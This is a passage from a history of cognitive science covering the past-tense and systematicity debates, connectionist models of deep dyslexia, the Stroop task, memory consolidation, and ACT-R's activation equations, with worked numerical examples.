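The dip and the coding were faults of one model, and others could try to repair them. Virginia Marchman and Kim Plunkett began a series of simulations of verb learning with *Token Frequency and Phonological Predictability in a Pattern Association Network* (1989). By 1991 they had concluded that a network without hidden units probably could not learn a verb system like that of English. Their networks, which had a hidden layer and were trained by backpropagation, made temporary errors on particular irregular verbs even though the training list stayed the same.

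In 1993 Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman trained a network on past tenses, gradually expanding its vocabulary from 20 verbs to 500. Gary Marcus, a former student of Pinker's, replied that the errors on irregular verbs still began only after an abrupt change in the training schedule, and that the network turned regular verbs into irregular ones more often than children do. Marcus, Pinker and others had earlier examined 11,521 irregular past tenses spoken by 83 children, and found that the typical child wrongly added "-ed" in only about 2.5% of cases. Most children therefore had no period like the one in the 1986 simulation when regularized forms were stronger than correct ones.

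Pinker meanwhile developed a theory with two mechanisms. According to *Words and Rules*, an associative memory stores irregular forms, and a rule that manipulates symbols produces regular ones. To say the past tense of a verb, a speaker looks for a stored form and applies the rule if there isn't one. The memory works partly by similarity, as a network does, which explains why people occasionally say *brang*. In *The past and future of the past tense*, Pinker and Ullman (2002) connected this theory to the brain. They proposed that declarative memory stores irregular forms and that the procedural system, which is also used for skills, computes regular ones, a division much like the one in ACT.

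In the same journal, McClelland and Patterson argued in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* that three of this theory's predictions had failed.

If children acquire a rule, they should start using it suddenly. Marcus and colleagues had reported that Adam's use of the regular ending rose from 0 to 100% within three months. But the 100% figure was based on eight verbs. James Hoeffner reanalysed the recordings and found that use of the ending grew gradually over about a year in all three children.

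A rule that covers any stem should apply equally well to all of them. Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes tested invented verbs and found that people preferred the regular past-tense ending more strongly when the verb resembled a group of reliably regular ones, such as those ending in an *f* or *sh* sound. Michael Ramscar found that meaning also affects the choice. People usually gave *frank* as the past tense of the invented verb *frink* when the context was about drinking, but they were more likely to say *frinked* when it was about blinking.

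Finally, brain damage should be able to remove the rule and spare the memory. Ullman and colleagues had described a patient who produced 69% of irregular past tenses correctly but only 20% of regular ones. McClelland and Patterson replied that regular forms are harder to pronounce, since they usually end in more consonants. Ten other patients who had done better on irregular verbs lost this advantage when researchers matched the words for difficulty of pronunciation.

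The evidence on similarity is the strongest of the three, but it counts against Pinker's single uniform rule more than against rules in general. Albright and Hayes explained their own results with a symbolic program that learns many overlapping rules and tracks how reliably each has worked. The evidence on brain damage is less settled, because Ullman's group had also reported patients with the opposite pattern, and networks can produce both patterns if damage to sound and damage to meaning have different effects.

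### The past tense after 2018

After 25 years of debate, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) could not say which side had won, although many language researchers had by then accepted that the statistics of what people hear matter a great deal. Networks had also become far more powerful. In 2018 the computational linguists Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell tried the problem again with an encoder-decoder network, which reads one word and then produces another, one sound at a time. It did not need triples of features, it learned almost the whole training list, and it gave the correct ending to nearly all the regular verbs it had not seen.

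A year later Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater trained networks of this kind repeatedly, each time from different random starting weights. The networks' answers for invented verbs changed from run to run, and even the average of those answers matched people's choices less well than Albright and Hayes's rule program did. In 2020 Kate McCurdy, Goldwater and Adam Lopez tested German plurals, which have no majority ending, and found that the network favoured the most common ending while German speakers varied their answers much more. These results counter the claim that a network cannot learn the regular past tense, but they leave the rule program as the better account of how English speakers inflect verbs they have never heard.

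### The argument from systematicity

While Pinker and Prince criticized one model, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn criticized the whole approach in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They called symbolic models "Classical" and defined them by two features. Their representations have parts that mean something on their own, and their processes respond to how those parts are arranged. A symbolic program can use a single operation to infer "P" from "P and Q", however complicated P and Q are. In a simple network, a unit for "A and B" may excite a unit for "A", but it does not contain that unit, and the modeller has to provide a separate connection for every such inference.

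On this definition, explicit rules are optional. A symbolic machine can have its program built into its wiring, as long as the data it works on are structured. A network that inflects verbs without rules would therefore not refute the symbolic view. Fodor and Pylyshyn based their own case on systematicity:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
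2. To have a thought is to be in a state that represents something. Connectionists agree, since they assign meanings to units or patterns of activity.
3. The best explanation of systematicity is that the two representations consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes are sensitive to the arrangement.
4. Connectionist representations do not have parts in this sense. The only basic relation between them is that one excites or inhibits another.
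5. A connectionist mind could therefore be able to think that John loves the girl and unable to think that the girl loves John. Nothing in the theory explains why we do not meet such minds.
6. So at the level that psychology describes, the mind is not a connectionist network.
7. Networks could still show how the brain carries out symbolic processes. They would then be theories of implementation, and psychology could go on as before.

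Linguists had long argued for mental structure from the claim that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences, an idealization that connectionists doubted. The argument from systematicity does not need it. Someone who learned English from a phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the claim to animals, though there the argument's first premise was a guess. They were "prepared to bet" that no animal could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle and yet be unable to learn the reverse.

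The seventh step annoyed connectionists most, because it meant their models could succeed without mattering to psychology. Fodor and Pylyshyn compared the brain to a VAX, a common computer of the time. Its circuits are a network of elements that switch on when their input is strong enough, but nobody would conclude that its programs work by spreading activation. They added that biophysics and quantum mechanics also describe what thinking depends on, and psychologists do not have to rewrite their theories to suit either.

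### Smolensky's reply and the tensor product

Smolensky gave networks a larger role than this but did not want to eliminate symbols entirely. In his view, units stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use, and a network settles on the state that best satisfies many soft constraints, any of which the others can outweigh. At a higher level, the result can look like hard rules applied in sequence, but real behaviour will usually depart from them somewhat. Symbolic theories would then resemble Newtonian physics, a good approximation to a more exact underlying theory.

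To answer the fourth premise, he also had to show how a pattern of activity could have parts. His solution, which he published in full in 1990, was the tensor product. It represents each person by one list of numbers, the filler, and each position in the relation by another, the role. The network multiplies every number in the filler by every number in its role and adds up the results over all the roles:

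$$\mathbf{s} = \sum_i \mathbf{f}_i \otimes \mathbf{r}_i$$

Suppose the filler for John is (1, 2) and the filler for Mary is (3, 1). The role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1). Each sentence then becomes a pattern over four units, which we can write as a square:

$$\text{John loves Mary} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

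$$\text{Mary loves John} = \begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The verb would need its own role, which would require longer lists, but it would add the same amount to both sentences. Without roles, both sentences would have the same sum, (4, 3), and the network could not represent who loves whom.

Multiplying each row by the role (1, 1), adding the products, and dividing by 2 gives the lover in "John loves Mary". The 2 is the role multiplied by itself in the same way (1 × 1 + 1 × 1). The top row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the bottom row gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the lover is (1, 2), or John. The same steps with the role (1, −1) give (3, 1), or Mary.

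A network can also operate on the whole pattern without extracting either person's filler from it. Fixed weights that keep the left column and reverse the sign of the right column turn the pattern for "John loves Mary" into the pattern for "Mary loves John". The same weights swap lover and loved for any two people, including people whose fillers the network has never received. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks lacked this kind of operation.

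The method needs many units. If a filler has 100 numbers and a role has 10, one relation takes 1,000 units. If a whole sentence can fill a role in another sentence, as in "Ann thinks that John loves Mary", each further level of nesting multiplies the number of units by 10.

### Fodor and McLaughlin's answer

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the tensor product does not have the right kind of parts. When a symbolic machine writes down "John loves Mary", it also writes down "John", and that symbol can affect what the machine does next. In the pattern above, no unit or group of units holds (1, 2). The activations are 4, −2, 3 and 1, and only these can affect other units. They argued that "John" therefore exists only in the theorist's analysis of the pattern.

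How much this matters depends on what an explanation of systematicity requires. The weights that swap lover and loved respond correctly to the pattern's structure, although they never act on a separate symbol for John. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued the same year that parts need only be recoverable by a reliable process, not physically present in the whole. A defender of symbols who insists on physical presence has to say what thinkers can do with such parts that they could not do with recoverable ones.

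Fodor and McLaughlin's other point is harder to answer. They said that a theory must explain why every mind is systematic, not just show that a network can be. A modeller who can build the network above can also build one that represents "John loves Mary" but has no pattern for "Mary loves John". Tensor products explain systematicity only if something makes brains use them. Kenneth Aizawa, another philosopher, later applied this argument to the symbolic side. A program can have a grammar in which "John" may appear only before the verb, so structured symbols do not guarantee systematicity either. Both sides needed a further assumption about what kind of system a mind is, and neither had an independent reason for it.

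Learning might have explained systematicity if networks that start without structure reliably developed it. In 1998 Marcus gave a simple case in which they do not. A network learns to copy binary numbers from examples that are all even, and so all end in 0. When it is then given an odd number, it still ends its answer in 0, whereas people who see a few of the same examples usually guess that the answer is the same as the input. The network fails because its learning rule changes a weight only if the unit sending the signal is active, and the input unit for the last digit was never on during training. Researchers have run much larger tests of systematicity since 2018.

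### Chater and Oaksford on levels

In 1990 the psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford questioned the charge that connectionist networks merely implement symbolic models. Fodor and Pylyshyn had assumed that a theory of mental processes does not depend on the machinery that carries them out. Chater and Oaksford replied with the connectionists' usual objection to separating Marr's levels, that the hardware limits which procedures can finish in time. This limit matters especially in everyday reasoning, where almost anything a person knows might bear on the next conclusion. If only certain procedures can search so much knowledge quickly on hardware like the brain's, then facts about the hardware are evidence about mental processes.

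This weakens the comparison with quantum mechanics. Computers and brains both obey quantum mechanics, so it cannot help anyone choose between a serial procedure and a parallel one, whereas the speed and wiring of neurons can. The VAX example still shows that a network at one level can support symbols at the next, but not that the symbols would work as psychologists had supposed.

### What each side had conceded by 2002

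Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed from the start that networks might handle mental processes that work by statistical inference, though they doubted there were many. They also accepted that the brain's layout may shape early vision and the control of movement. Pinker went further and assigned irregular forms to a memory with some of the properties of Rumelhart and McClelland's network. By 2002, Pinker and Ullman treated irregular forms simply as words, which needed no special module, and held that both words and rules can express the past tense.

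By 2002, connectionists had given up most of the details of the 1986 model, including the triples of features, the single layer of weights and the sudden change in vocabulary. McClelland and Patterson argued for one mechanism that uses both the sound and the meaning of a verb, which answers the objection about *rang* and *wrung*. They still rejected a separate mechanism for rules, but they accepted rules as approximate descriptions of how people speak, as Rumelhart and McClelland had in 1986.

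In 1993 Prince and Smolensky, who had been opponents in 1988, proposed Optimality Theory, in which each language has its own ranking of constraints on how words may sound. Speakers choose the form that does best on the highest-ranked constraints, even if it violates others. The constraints apply to symbolic structures of the kind Prince had defended, and the idea that one constraint can outweigh another came from Smolensky's work on networks. Many linguists who study sound patterns adopted the theory over the next decade.

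## Neural networks explain brain damage, memory and self-control, 1988 to 2001

While linguists and philosophers argued about rules, neuropsychologists were studying how brain damage affects the mind. Their theories were mostly diagrams, with boxes for stores of knowledge and arrows for the routes between them. A diagram could show which box a patient had lost, but nobody could run it to predict the patient's mistakes. Connectionists offered a model that researchers could train on a task, damage, and then test like a patient.

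### Why one injury makes two kinds of reading error

Some people with brain damage read RIVER aloud as "ocean". This disorder, deep dyslexia, also leads them to confuse words that look alike, such as SCANDAL and "sandals", and to make errors of both kinds, such as "skirt" for SHIRT. They cannot sound out invented words, so they seem to read through meaning alone. By 1980 the psychologist Max Coltheart had gathered 17 cases, and nearly all showed the same mixture. Diagrams of the reading process could explain errors of meaning by damage near the store of meanings, and visual errors by damage nearer the letters. But this required two injuries and did not explain why the two kinds of error occur together.

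In 1991, Geoffrey Hinton and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice built a network that produced the mixture of reading errors seen in deep dyslexia from a single injury. *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes the network in detail and tests which of its features mattered. The network learned the meanings of 40 short words. It had 28 units for letters in particular positions, 40 hidden units, and 68 units for features of meaning such as "has legs" or "found on farms". Another 60 "clean-up" units received activation from the meaning units and sent activation back, which let the network revise its first guess at a word's meaning. The network processed each word over seven time steps. A form of backpropagation adjusted the weights until it got all 40 words right, after about 1,000 passes through the list.

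The loop creates attractors, which are patterns of activity that the network settles into from any sufficiently similar pattern. The set of starting patterns that lead to an attractor is its basin. The meaning of each word became an attractor. If the letters C-A-T first produce a rough version of the meaning of *cat*, the clean-up units push it towards the exact one.

CAT and COT share two letters, and networks tend to respond to similar inputs in similar ways, so the first guesses at their meanings lie close together, although one word means an animal and the other a bed. Training separates them by placing the border between their basins in the narrow gap between the guesses. If damage moves that border slightly, the guess for CAT can fall into the basin for *cot*. Damage can also push the guess into the basin for *dog*, which is nearby because cats and dogs share many features.

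Hinton and Shallice removed random units or connections, or added noise to the weights, and tested the network on all 40 words. They counted an answer only if the final pattern was close to the meaning of one word and clearly closer to it than to any other. Otherwise they recorded no response.

| Answer to CAT | Relation to CAT | Share of errors if the network guessed at random |
|---|---|---|
| *cot* | Shares a letter | 30% |
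| *dog* | Same category | 12% |
| *rat* | Both | 6% |
| *mug* | Neither | 52% |

Damage at almost any point in the network produced a higher ratio of related to unrelated errors than guessing would. Damage near the letters favoured visual errors and damage near the meanings favoured errors of meaning, but even damage confined to the clean-up loop produced visual errors more often than expected by chance.

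Some errors of both kinds would occur by coincidence, since a visual error may happen to land on a word from the same category. With $V$ purely visual errors and $S$ errors purely of meaning, the expected number is:

$$M = V\,\frac{s}{1-s} + S\,\frac{v}{1-v}$$

Here $v$ (0.36) is the chance that two words in the list look alike, and $s$ (0.18) is the chance that they share a category. With ten errors of each kind, the formula predicts about eight mixed errors. The network made more mixed errors than predicted after all but one type of damage. Two patients in earlier studies had also made more than the formula predicts.

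#### What the result depends on

Plaut and Shallice rearranged the layers, replaced backpropagation with another learning method, and added a second network that turned meanings into sounds. The damaged networks still produced the mixture of errors as long as attractors were working somewhere beyond the damage. A version whose hidden layer had one unit for each word did not. It made errors of meaning barely more often than chance, and over a fifth of those were readings of CAN as "mug". Plaut and Shallice took this as a hint that distributed representations matter, but not as proof that no network with word units could work.

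Their larger network also made an error that nobody had designed it to make. GR, the first patient described with the disorder, had made the same kind of error, reading SYMPATHY as "orchestra", presumably by way of *symphony*. Explaining this with a diagram requires two separate failures. In the network, damage to the reading half can leave a pattern close to the meaning of a similar-looking word. The undamaged speaking half then cleans up the pattern and sometimes settles on a word with a related meaning.

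Deep dyslexics also read concrete words, such as *table*, better than abstract ones, such as *justice*. Plaut and Shallice reproduced this by giving concrete words more features, which let the clean-up units build stronger attractors for them. Severe damage to the clean-up units reversed the advantage. The patient CAV showed the same reversal, reading 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, but was the only such patient on record.

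The damaged networks matched the kinds of errors patients made much better than the number. When seven patients failed to read a word, they said a wrong word instead of nothing between 25% and 95% of the time. Most of the damaged networks did so less than 10% of the time. The networks' low rate depended partly on an arbitrary test for what counted as an answer, and adding the speaking half raised it, though usually not to 50%. Three patients who made errors of meaning but no purely visual ones were harder to explain. Two of them could often define words they could not say, so they may have noticed and suppressed their visual errors. Plaut and Shallice admitted that neither this explanation nor chance differences between injuries was fully satisfactory.

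#### Is removing connections like having a stroke?

Small (1991), in *Focal and Diffuse Lesions of Cognitive Models*, objected that modellers who took care to design plausible networks then damaged them unrealistically. A stroke destroys neighbouring tissue supplied by one blood vessel, whatever that tissue does. Deleting a random quarter of the connections in a layer is more like a disease that thins out cells across the brain. Most networks cannot simulate a stroke because their units have no positions in space.

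The objection is strongest against claims about where an injury must be. It matters less for the mixture of errors, which appeared with all three ways of damaging the network and almost wherever the damage was. Other evidence does not involve damage. People with healthy brains make both visual errors and errors of meaning when they try to recognize degraded words, and *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* reports that a network of this kind does the same when its input is degraded.

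Coltheart argued that deep dyslexics read with the right hemisphere, which plays little part in most people's reading, rather than with a damaged version of the normal system. Plaut and Shallice replied that the right hemisphere might read by the same principles, only less well. They also cited a patient with many of the symptoms who lost the ability to read after a second stroke in the left hemisphere. In 2001 Coltheart and his colleagues published a model that applies explicit rules to turn letters into sounds. It simulated other reading disorders, but they left deep dyslexia out because they did not think it reflected the normal reading system.

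The simulations also undermined a common way of inferring how the brain is organized from patients' impairments. After one type of damage, Hinton and Shallice's network got 75% of food words right but at most 34% of the words in any other category. A neuropsychologist who saw this pattern in a patient might conclude that the brain stores food words separately. But the effect did not appear in a second network that differed only in its random starting weights, and neither network had a separate store for food words.

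### Naming the ink

Networks are a less obvious way to explain control of attention, because following an instruction looks like applying a rule. The standard test dates from 1935, when the psychologist John Ridley Stroop studied words printed in coloured ink. People take about 600 milliseconds to name the colour of a row of Xs. They take about 100 milliseconds longer if the letters spell a different colour, and 20 to 50 milliseconds less if the letters spell the same colour. Reading the word takes about 400 milliseconds, whatever the colour of the ink.

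One explanation was that people read so fast that the word reaches the point of decision first. In that case, showing the colour early should reverse the effect. Margrit and Wilhelm Glaser tried this in 1982, but the colour did not slow reading even with a head start of 400 milliseconds. Another explanation was that reading is automatic, while naming colours needs attention. Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar tested this in 1988 by teaching people to call four shapes by the names of colours. After a day of practice, the colour of a shape interfered with naming the shape, but the shape did not interfere with naming its colour, so colour naming looked automatic compared with the new task. After 20 days, the shapes interfered strongly with colour naming.

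In *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990) concluded that word reading and colour naming differ only in the strength of their pathways. Their network has one pathway for colours and another for words, which meet at two response units, "red" and "green". They trained it on word reading ten times as often as on colour naming, and never on conflicting words and colours. After training, the weights in the word pathway were larger.

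Two task units, one for each instruction, control attention. Each hidden unit has a bias of −4, which keeps it almost inactive. The task unit for colour naming adds 4 to the hidden units in the colour pathway, which puts them on the steepest part of their S-shaped curve, where they respond most to input. The hidden units in the word pathway keep their bias, but a word can still partly activate them. The word GREEN sends 2.63 to its hidden unit, for a sum of −1.37 and an activation of 0.20. When the task is word reading, the ignored colour sends only 2.20 to its hidden unit, for an activation of 0.14.

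Suppose that the weights from the hidden units to the responses are 1.3 for colours and 2.5 for words, positive for the matching response and negative for the other. Each response has a counter, which grows at each time step by a tenth of the amount by which its unit's activation exceeds its rival's. The network answers when a counter reaches 1. Leaving out noise and the gradual build-up of activation in the full model, the times when "red" is the correct answer are:

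| Task | What appears | Sum at "red" | Activation of "red" | Steps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the ink | RED in red | 1.54 | 0.82 | 15 |
| Name the ink | XXX in red | 1.04 | 0.74 | 21 |
| Name the ink | GREEN in red | 0.54 | 0.63 | 38 |
| Read the word | RED in red | 2.35 | 0.91 | 12 |
| Read the word | RED, no colour | 2.16 | 0.90 | 13 |
| Read the word | RED in green | 1.98 | 0.88 | 13 |

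The word adds or subtracts the same 0.5 of input, but a conflicting word slows the response by about three times as many steps as a matching word saves. The S-shaped curve flattens as activation rises, so adding input changes activation less than removing the same amount does. The counter widens the difference, because halving its speed doubles the time. Several psychologists had thought that the speedup and the slowdown needed separate mechanisms.

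To simulate the experiment with shapes, Cohen and colleagues added a third pathway and gave it the same amount of practice as the volunteers. The shapes and colours swapped roles, as they did in people. But after five days of practice, the two tasks interfered strongly with each other in people and only slightly in the model. The model also needed an extra, slower pathway to match the first days of practice. Words that appeared well before the ink interfered less in people, but not in the model. Cohen and colleagues also adjusted the strength of attention between experiments and converted the model's steps into milliseconds by fitting them to the data, so the pattern across conditions is better evidence than the exact times.

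A production system published by Earl Hunt and Marcy Lansman in 1986 had done worse. It read words no faster than it named colours, and colours interfered with its reading. Cohen and colleagues could not tell whether the approach or the particular program caused these failures. Later models with production rules did much better. In 2003 Ardi Roelofs combined such rules with spreading activation in a model that also accounted for the timing results the network had missed.

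### From task units to the prefrontal cortex

Cohen and colleagues had assumed that some other part of the mind switches the task units on. In 1992 Jonathan Cohen and the psychiatrist David Servan-Schreiber proposed a place for these units in the brain, the prefrontal cortex at the front of the frontal lobes. They also proposed a role for dopamine, a chemical that changes how strongly neurons respond to other signals. They represented it by a number called gain, $g$, in the formula for a unit's activation:

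$$a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(g\,\cdot\,net\,+\,b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the unit's bias. Lowering the gain makes a unit respond less to its input. With a net input of 2 and no bias, for example, activation falls from 0.88 at a gain of 1 to 0.77 at a gain of 0.6.

They applied this to schizophrenia, on the hypothesis that dopamine is less active than normal in patients' prefrontal cortex. Patients are slower than other people at all parts of the Stroop task, especially naming the ink colour of a conflicting word. Reducing the gain of only the task units had the same effect. In the example above, if a weakened task unit supplies 3 instead of 4, naming the colour of Xs takes 23 steps instead of 21, but naming the ink colour of a conflicting word takes 46 instead of 38.

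The same reduction accounted for patients' difficulty with two other tasks, spotting a letter that counts as a target only if the right letter came before it and using the start of a sentence to choose between two meanings of a word. Explaining three tasks with one change is stronger evidence than fitting each task separately. Small also considered this kind of damage more plausible than most, because it models a disorder with no single site by changing many units slightly. The evidence from the Stroop task later became less secure. Many early studies had timed patients on whole cards of words. When researchers timed each word separately, patients often slowed by a normal amount but made more errors.

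In 2001, Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen extended the idea into a general theory of the prefrontal cortex. They proposed that it holds patterns of activity that represent goals and bias other pathways towards whatever the goal requires. People need this most when the right response is weaker than a habitual one, as in the Stroop task, when they must name the colour of a word's ink instead of reading the word. Miller and Cohen's evidence came partly from monkeys, whose prefrontal neurons keep firing while the animal remembers an instruction and fire differently for different rules. Patients with frontal damage also struggle with the Stroop task. In a brain-scanning study by Angus MacDonald and colleagues in 2000, part of the left prefrontal cortex was more active when people prepared to name the ink colour than when they prepared to read the word.

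These findings show that the region holds the current goal, but not how the goal takes effect. A production system also keeps its goal in an active memory, and a rule that begins "if the goal is to name the ink" depends on that memory as much as a network depends on its task unit. The network had the advantage of describing the goal's influence as extra input that makes some cells more responsive, an effect physiologists could look for. According to LibreTexts' *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing The Stroop Model*, modellers have since changed the Stroop network's labels and applied it to a remarkably wide range of phenomena.

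### Networks that forget

Gradual learning from mixed examples worked well for reading and colour naming, but networks could quickly lose what they had learned when they were then trained only on new examples. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen (not the Cohen of the Stroop model) trained a network by backpropagation on the 17 addition problems that involve a 1, such as 4 + 1, until it solved them all. Then they trained it on the problems that involve a 2. After a single pass through the new problems, it got many of the old ones wrong.

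They also simulated a 1959 experiment in which people learned a one-word answer to each item on a list, then a second answer to the same items. By the end, people still remembered about half of the first answers, but the network retained almost none. Changing the number of hidden units, the learning rate or the amount of initial practice did not solve the problem.

A single unit is enough to show the cause. Suppose that nine input units represent an item and one more represents the list it belongs to. The output is simply the weighted sum, and it should be 1 for the item in list 1 and 0 for the same item in list 2. The delta rule changes the weights of all active inputs equally:

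| Training | Weight from each item unit | Weight from list 1 | Weight from list 2 | Output for list 1 | Output for list 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Then list 2 only | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Both lists, mixed from the start | 0.053 | 0.526 | −0.474 | 1.00 | 0 |

Learning the second list reduces the nine weights that the first list relied on, because nothing in the training protects them. If training alternates between the two lists, the same rule finds weights that satisfy both. The network therefore has enough capacity for both lists, but it loses what it learned earlier once training on it stops.

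Critics of connectionism could treat this forgetting as a fatal defect. A system such as ACT stores each fact separately, so a new fact may slow the retrieval of old ones but does not erase them. Since the 1970s, Stephen Grossberg had designed networks that protect old categories when they learn new ones, and other modellers reduced forgetting by making the patterns for different items overlap less. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the brain has the same problem and has evolved a solution.

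### Why the brain might need two memories

In 1953 a surgeon treating Henry Molaison, long known as H.M., for severe epilepsy removed much of his hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each temporal lobe. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events and lost many from the years before the operation, but he kept older memories and could still learn skills. Evidence from similar patients suggested that memories depend on the hippocampus at first and gradually stop depending on it. Nobody had a good explanation of why a brain would store a memory in one place and then spend years moving it elsewhere.

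McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly argued that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, works like a backpropagation network. It has to learn slowly because it extracts what many experiences have in common, and each experience is only a small sample. They illustrated this with a network, designed by David Rumelhart, that learned facts about eight plants and animals. With gradual training it first separated plants from animals, then birds from fish, and only later one bird from another. They then taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims but does not fly. When they presented the penguin facts alone, the network learned them quickly but lost some of its knowledge about other animals. When they mixed those facts with the old ones, it learned more slowly but kept almost everything.

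In their theory, the hippocampus records each experience immediately and replays it to the cortex, mixed with other experiences. It can learn quickly without much interference because few of its cells are active at a time. If each memory activates a random half of 1,000 units, two memories share about 250. If each activates 1%, they rarely share any. But memories that overlap so little are poor at showing what experiences have in common, so one system could not both record individual experiences and learn what they share. David Marr had proposed in 1971 that the hippocampus is a temporary store, and the new theory explained why the brain would need one.

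They also described the transfer in equations. If $S_h$ is the strength of a memory in the hippocampus and $S_c$ its strength in the cortex, then over each interval:

$$\Delta S_h = -D\,S_h, \qquad \Delta S_c = C\,S_h$$

The full version also lets the cortical memory fade. Suppose that the hippocampal memory halves every week ($D$ = 0.5), that $C$ is 0.4, and that the cortex starts with a trace of 0.1:

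| Weeks after learning | In the hippocampus | In the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

The last column shows what remains if the hippocampus is destroyed at that point. Older memories therefore survive better than new ones. Jeansok Kim and Michael Fanselow had found this pattern in 1992. Rats that had received shocks in a box lost almost all their fear of the box if the hippocampus was damaged a day later, but kept most of it if the damage came after four weeks. McClelland and colleagues reproduced the results by training a network on background knowledge while a simulated hippocampus replayed the new memory less and less often.

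Replay had some direct support. Matthew Wilson and McNaughton reported in 1994 that when cells in a rat's hippocampus fired together as it explored, they tended to fire together again during the sleep that followed. This fits the theory, although the correlation alone does not show that the cortex learns anything from replay.

Evidence from people was more mixed. In 1997 Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch pointed to patients with extensive hippocampal damage who had lost detailed personal memories from throughout their lives, and argued that such memories always depend on the hippocampus. If so, the transfer to the cortex applies mainly to general knowledge. In the same year Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus had been damaged at birth or in childhood. They could not reliably remember what had happened that day, but they had learned to speak,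 read and write and knew many facts. These cases support a division between memory for events and memory for facts. They also show that the cortex can learn a great deal with little help from replay, perhaps because everyday life repeats most facts.

In 2007 Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and colleagues challenged the claim that the cortex must learn slowly. Their rats spent weeks learning which flavour of food was buried at which place in an arena. The rats then learned new pairs of flavour and place in a single trial, and still remembered them after the hippocampus was destroyed just two days later. In 2013 McClelland returned to the penguin network and found that it could learn a new fact quickly, with little interference, if the fact was consistent with what it had already learned. Adding a bird that flies requires smaller changes to the weights than adding a penguin. He revised the theory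 so that the speed of learning in the cortex depends on prior knowledge.

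## Production systems are tested in the brain scanner, 1997 to 2026

While network modellers were linking their models to brain damage and brain cells, the evidence for production systems still came almost entirely from people's answers and response times. Many different sequences of hidden steps can produce the same answer in the same time, so modellers had a lot of freedom in choosing the steps. Around 2000, John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon began to check ACT-R's steps with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures the BOLD signal, a change in blood oxygen that follows neural activity by a few seconds.

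### Modules and buffers

The scans could test ACT-R only if the architecture had parts that might correspond to parts of the brain. EPIC, published in 1997, had shown how to connect simulated senses and muscles to a production system, and ACT-R's developers adopted much of its design. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (2004), by Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, describes the resulting ACT-R as a set of modules that work at the same time, each doing one kind of job. A visual module identifies objects, a manual module controls the hands, a declarative module retrieves facts and a goal module keeps track of what the person is trying to do. Later versions add an imaginal module, which holds intermediate results.

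Each module puts its results in a buffer, which can hold only one chunk. In ACT-R a chunk is a single fact or object, not a learned rule as in Soar. Production rules can read and change the buffers but nothing else inside the modules. Only one rule fires at a time, and each cycle takes about 50 milliseconds. To solve 7x + 3 = 38, a model might go through these steps:

1. The visual module reads the parts of the equation.
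2. A rule sets the goal of removing the "+ 3".
3. Another rule asks the declarative module for 38 − 3, and the module returns 35.
4. A third rule has the imaginal module change the equation to 7x = 35.
5. The model repeats steps 2 to 4 to divide 35 by 7, and the manual module then presses the 5 key.

### How quickly a fact comes to mind

The declarative module takes longer to retrieve some facts than others. ACT-R gives each fact $i$ a base-level activation, which depends on how often and how recently the person has used it:

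$$B_i = \ln \sum_{j=1}^{n} t_j^{-d}$$

Here $t_j$ is the number of seconds since the $j$th use, and $d$, the rate of decay, is normally 0.5. In 1991 Anderson and Lael Schooler found that the odds that a person will need a piece of information again depend on its past use in roughly the way this formula describes.

A fact's total activation $A$ is its base level plus a boost from whatever the person is attending to. The probability $P$ of retrieving the fact and the time $T$ this takes are:

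$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(A-\tau)/s}}, \qquad T = F e^{-A}$$

The threshold $\tau$ and the time scale $F$ vary between models, and the noise $s$ is usually about 0.4. The table assumes a threshold of −1, a time scale of 0.13 seconds and no boost.

| Past uses of the fact | Sum | Activation | Chance of retrieval | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, 100 seconds ago | 0.1 | −2.30 | 4% | 1.3 |
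| Once, 4 seconds ago | 0.5 | −0.69 | 68% | 0.26 |
| Both of these | 0.6 | −0.51 | 77% | 0.22 |
| Ten times, all about 100 seconds ago | 1.0 | 0 | 92% | 0.13 |

Peter Pirolli and Anderson had collected data suitable for testing these equations in an experiment in 1985. Participants spent ten days practising sentences about people and places, like those in Anderson's 1974 experiment. Some sentences used a person and a place that each appeared in three sentences, while others used a person and a place that appeared in only one. By the end, participants recognized the three-sentence kind faster than they had recognized the one-sentence kind at the start. The predicted times correlated with the observed ones at 0.986, a figure that does not depend on the two numbers the modellers fitted to the data.

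ACT-R chooses between rules in a similar way. Each rule's utility is the estimated chance that it will lead to the goal, multiplied by the value of the goal, minus the time it will take. Random noise varies the utilities from cycle to cycle, and the rule with the highest utility fires. When two rules compete and one has a utility one point higher, that rule fires about 88% of the time with the usual amount of noise.

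### From busy modules to a brain signal

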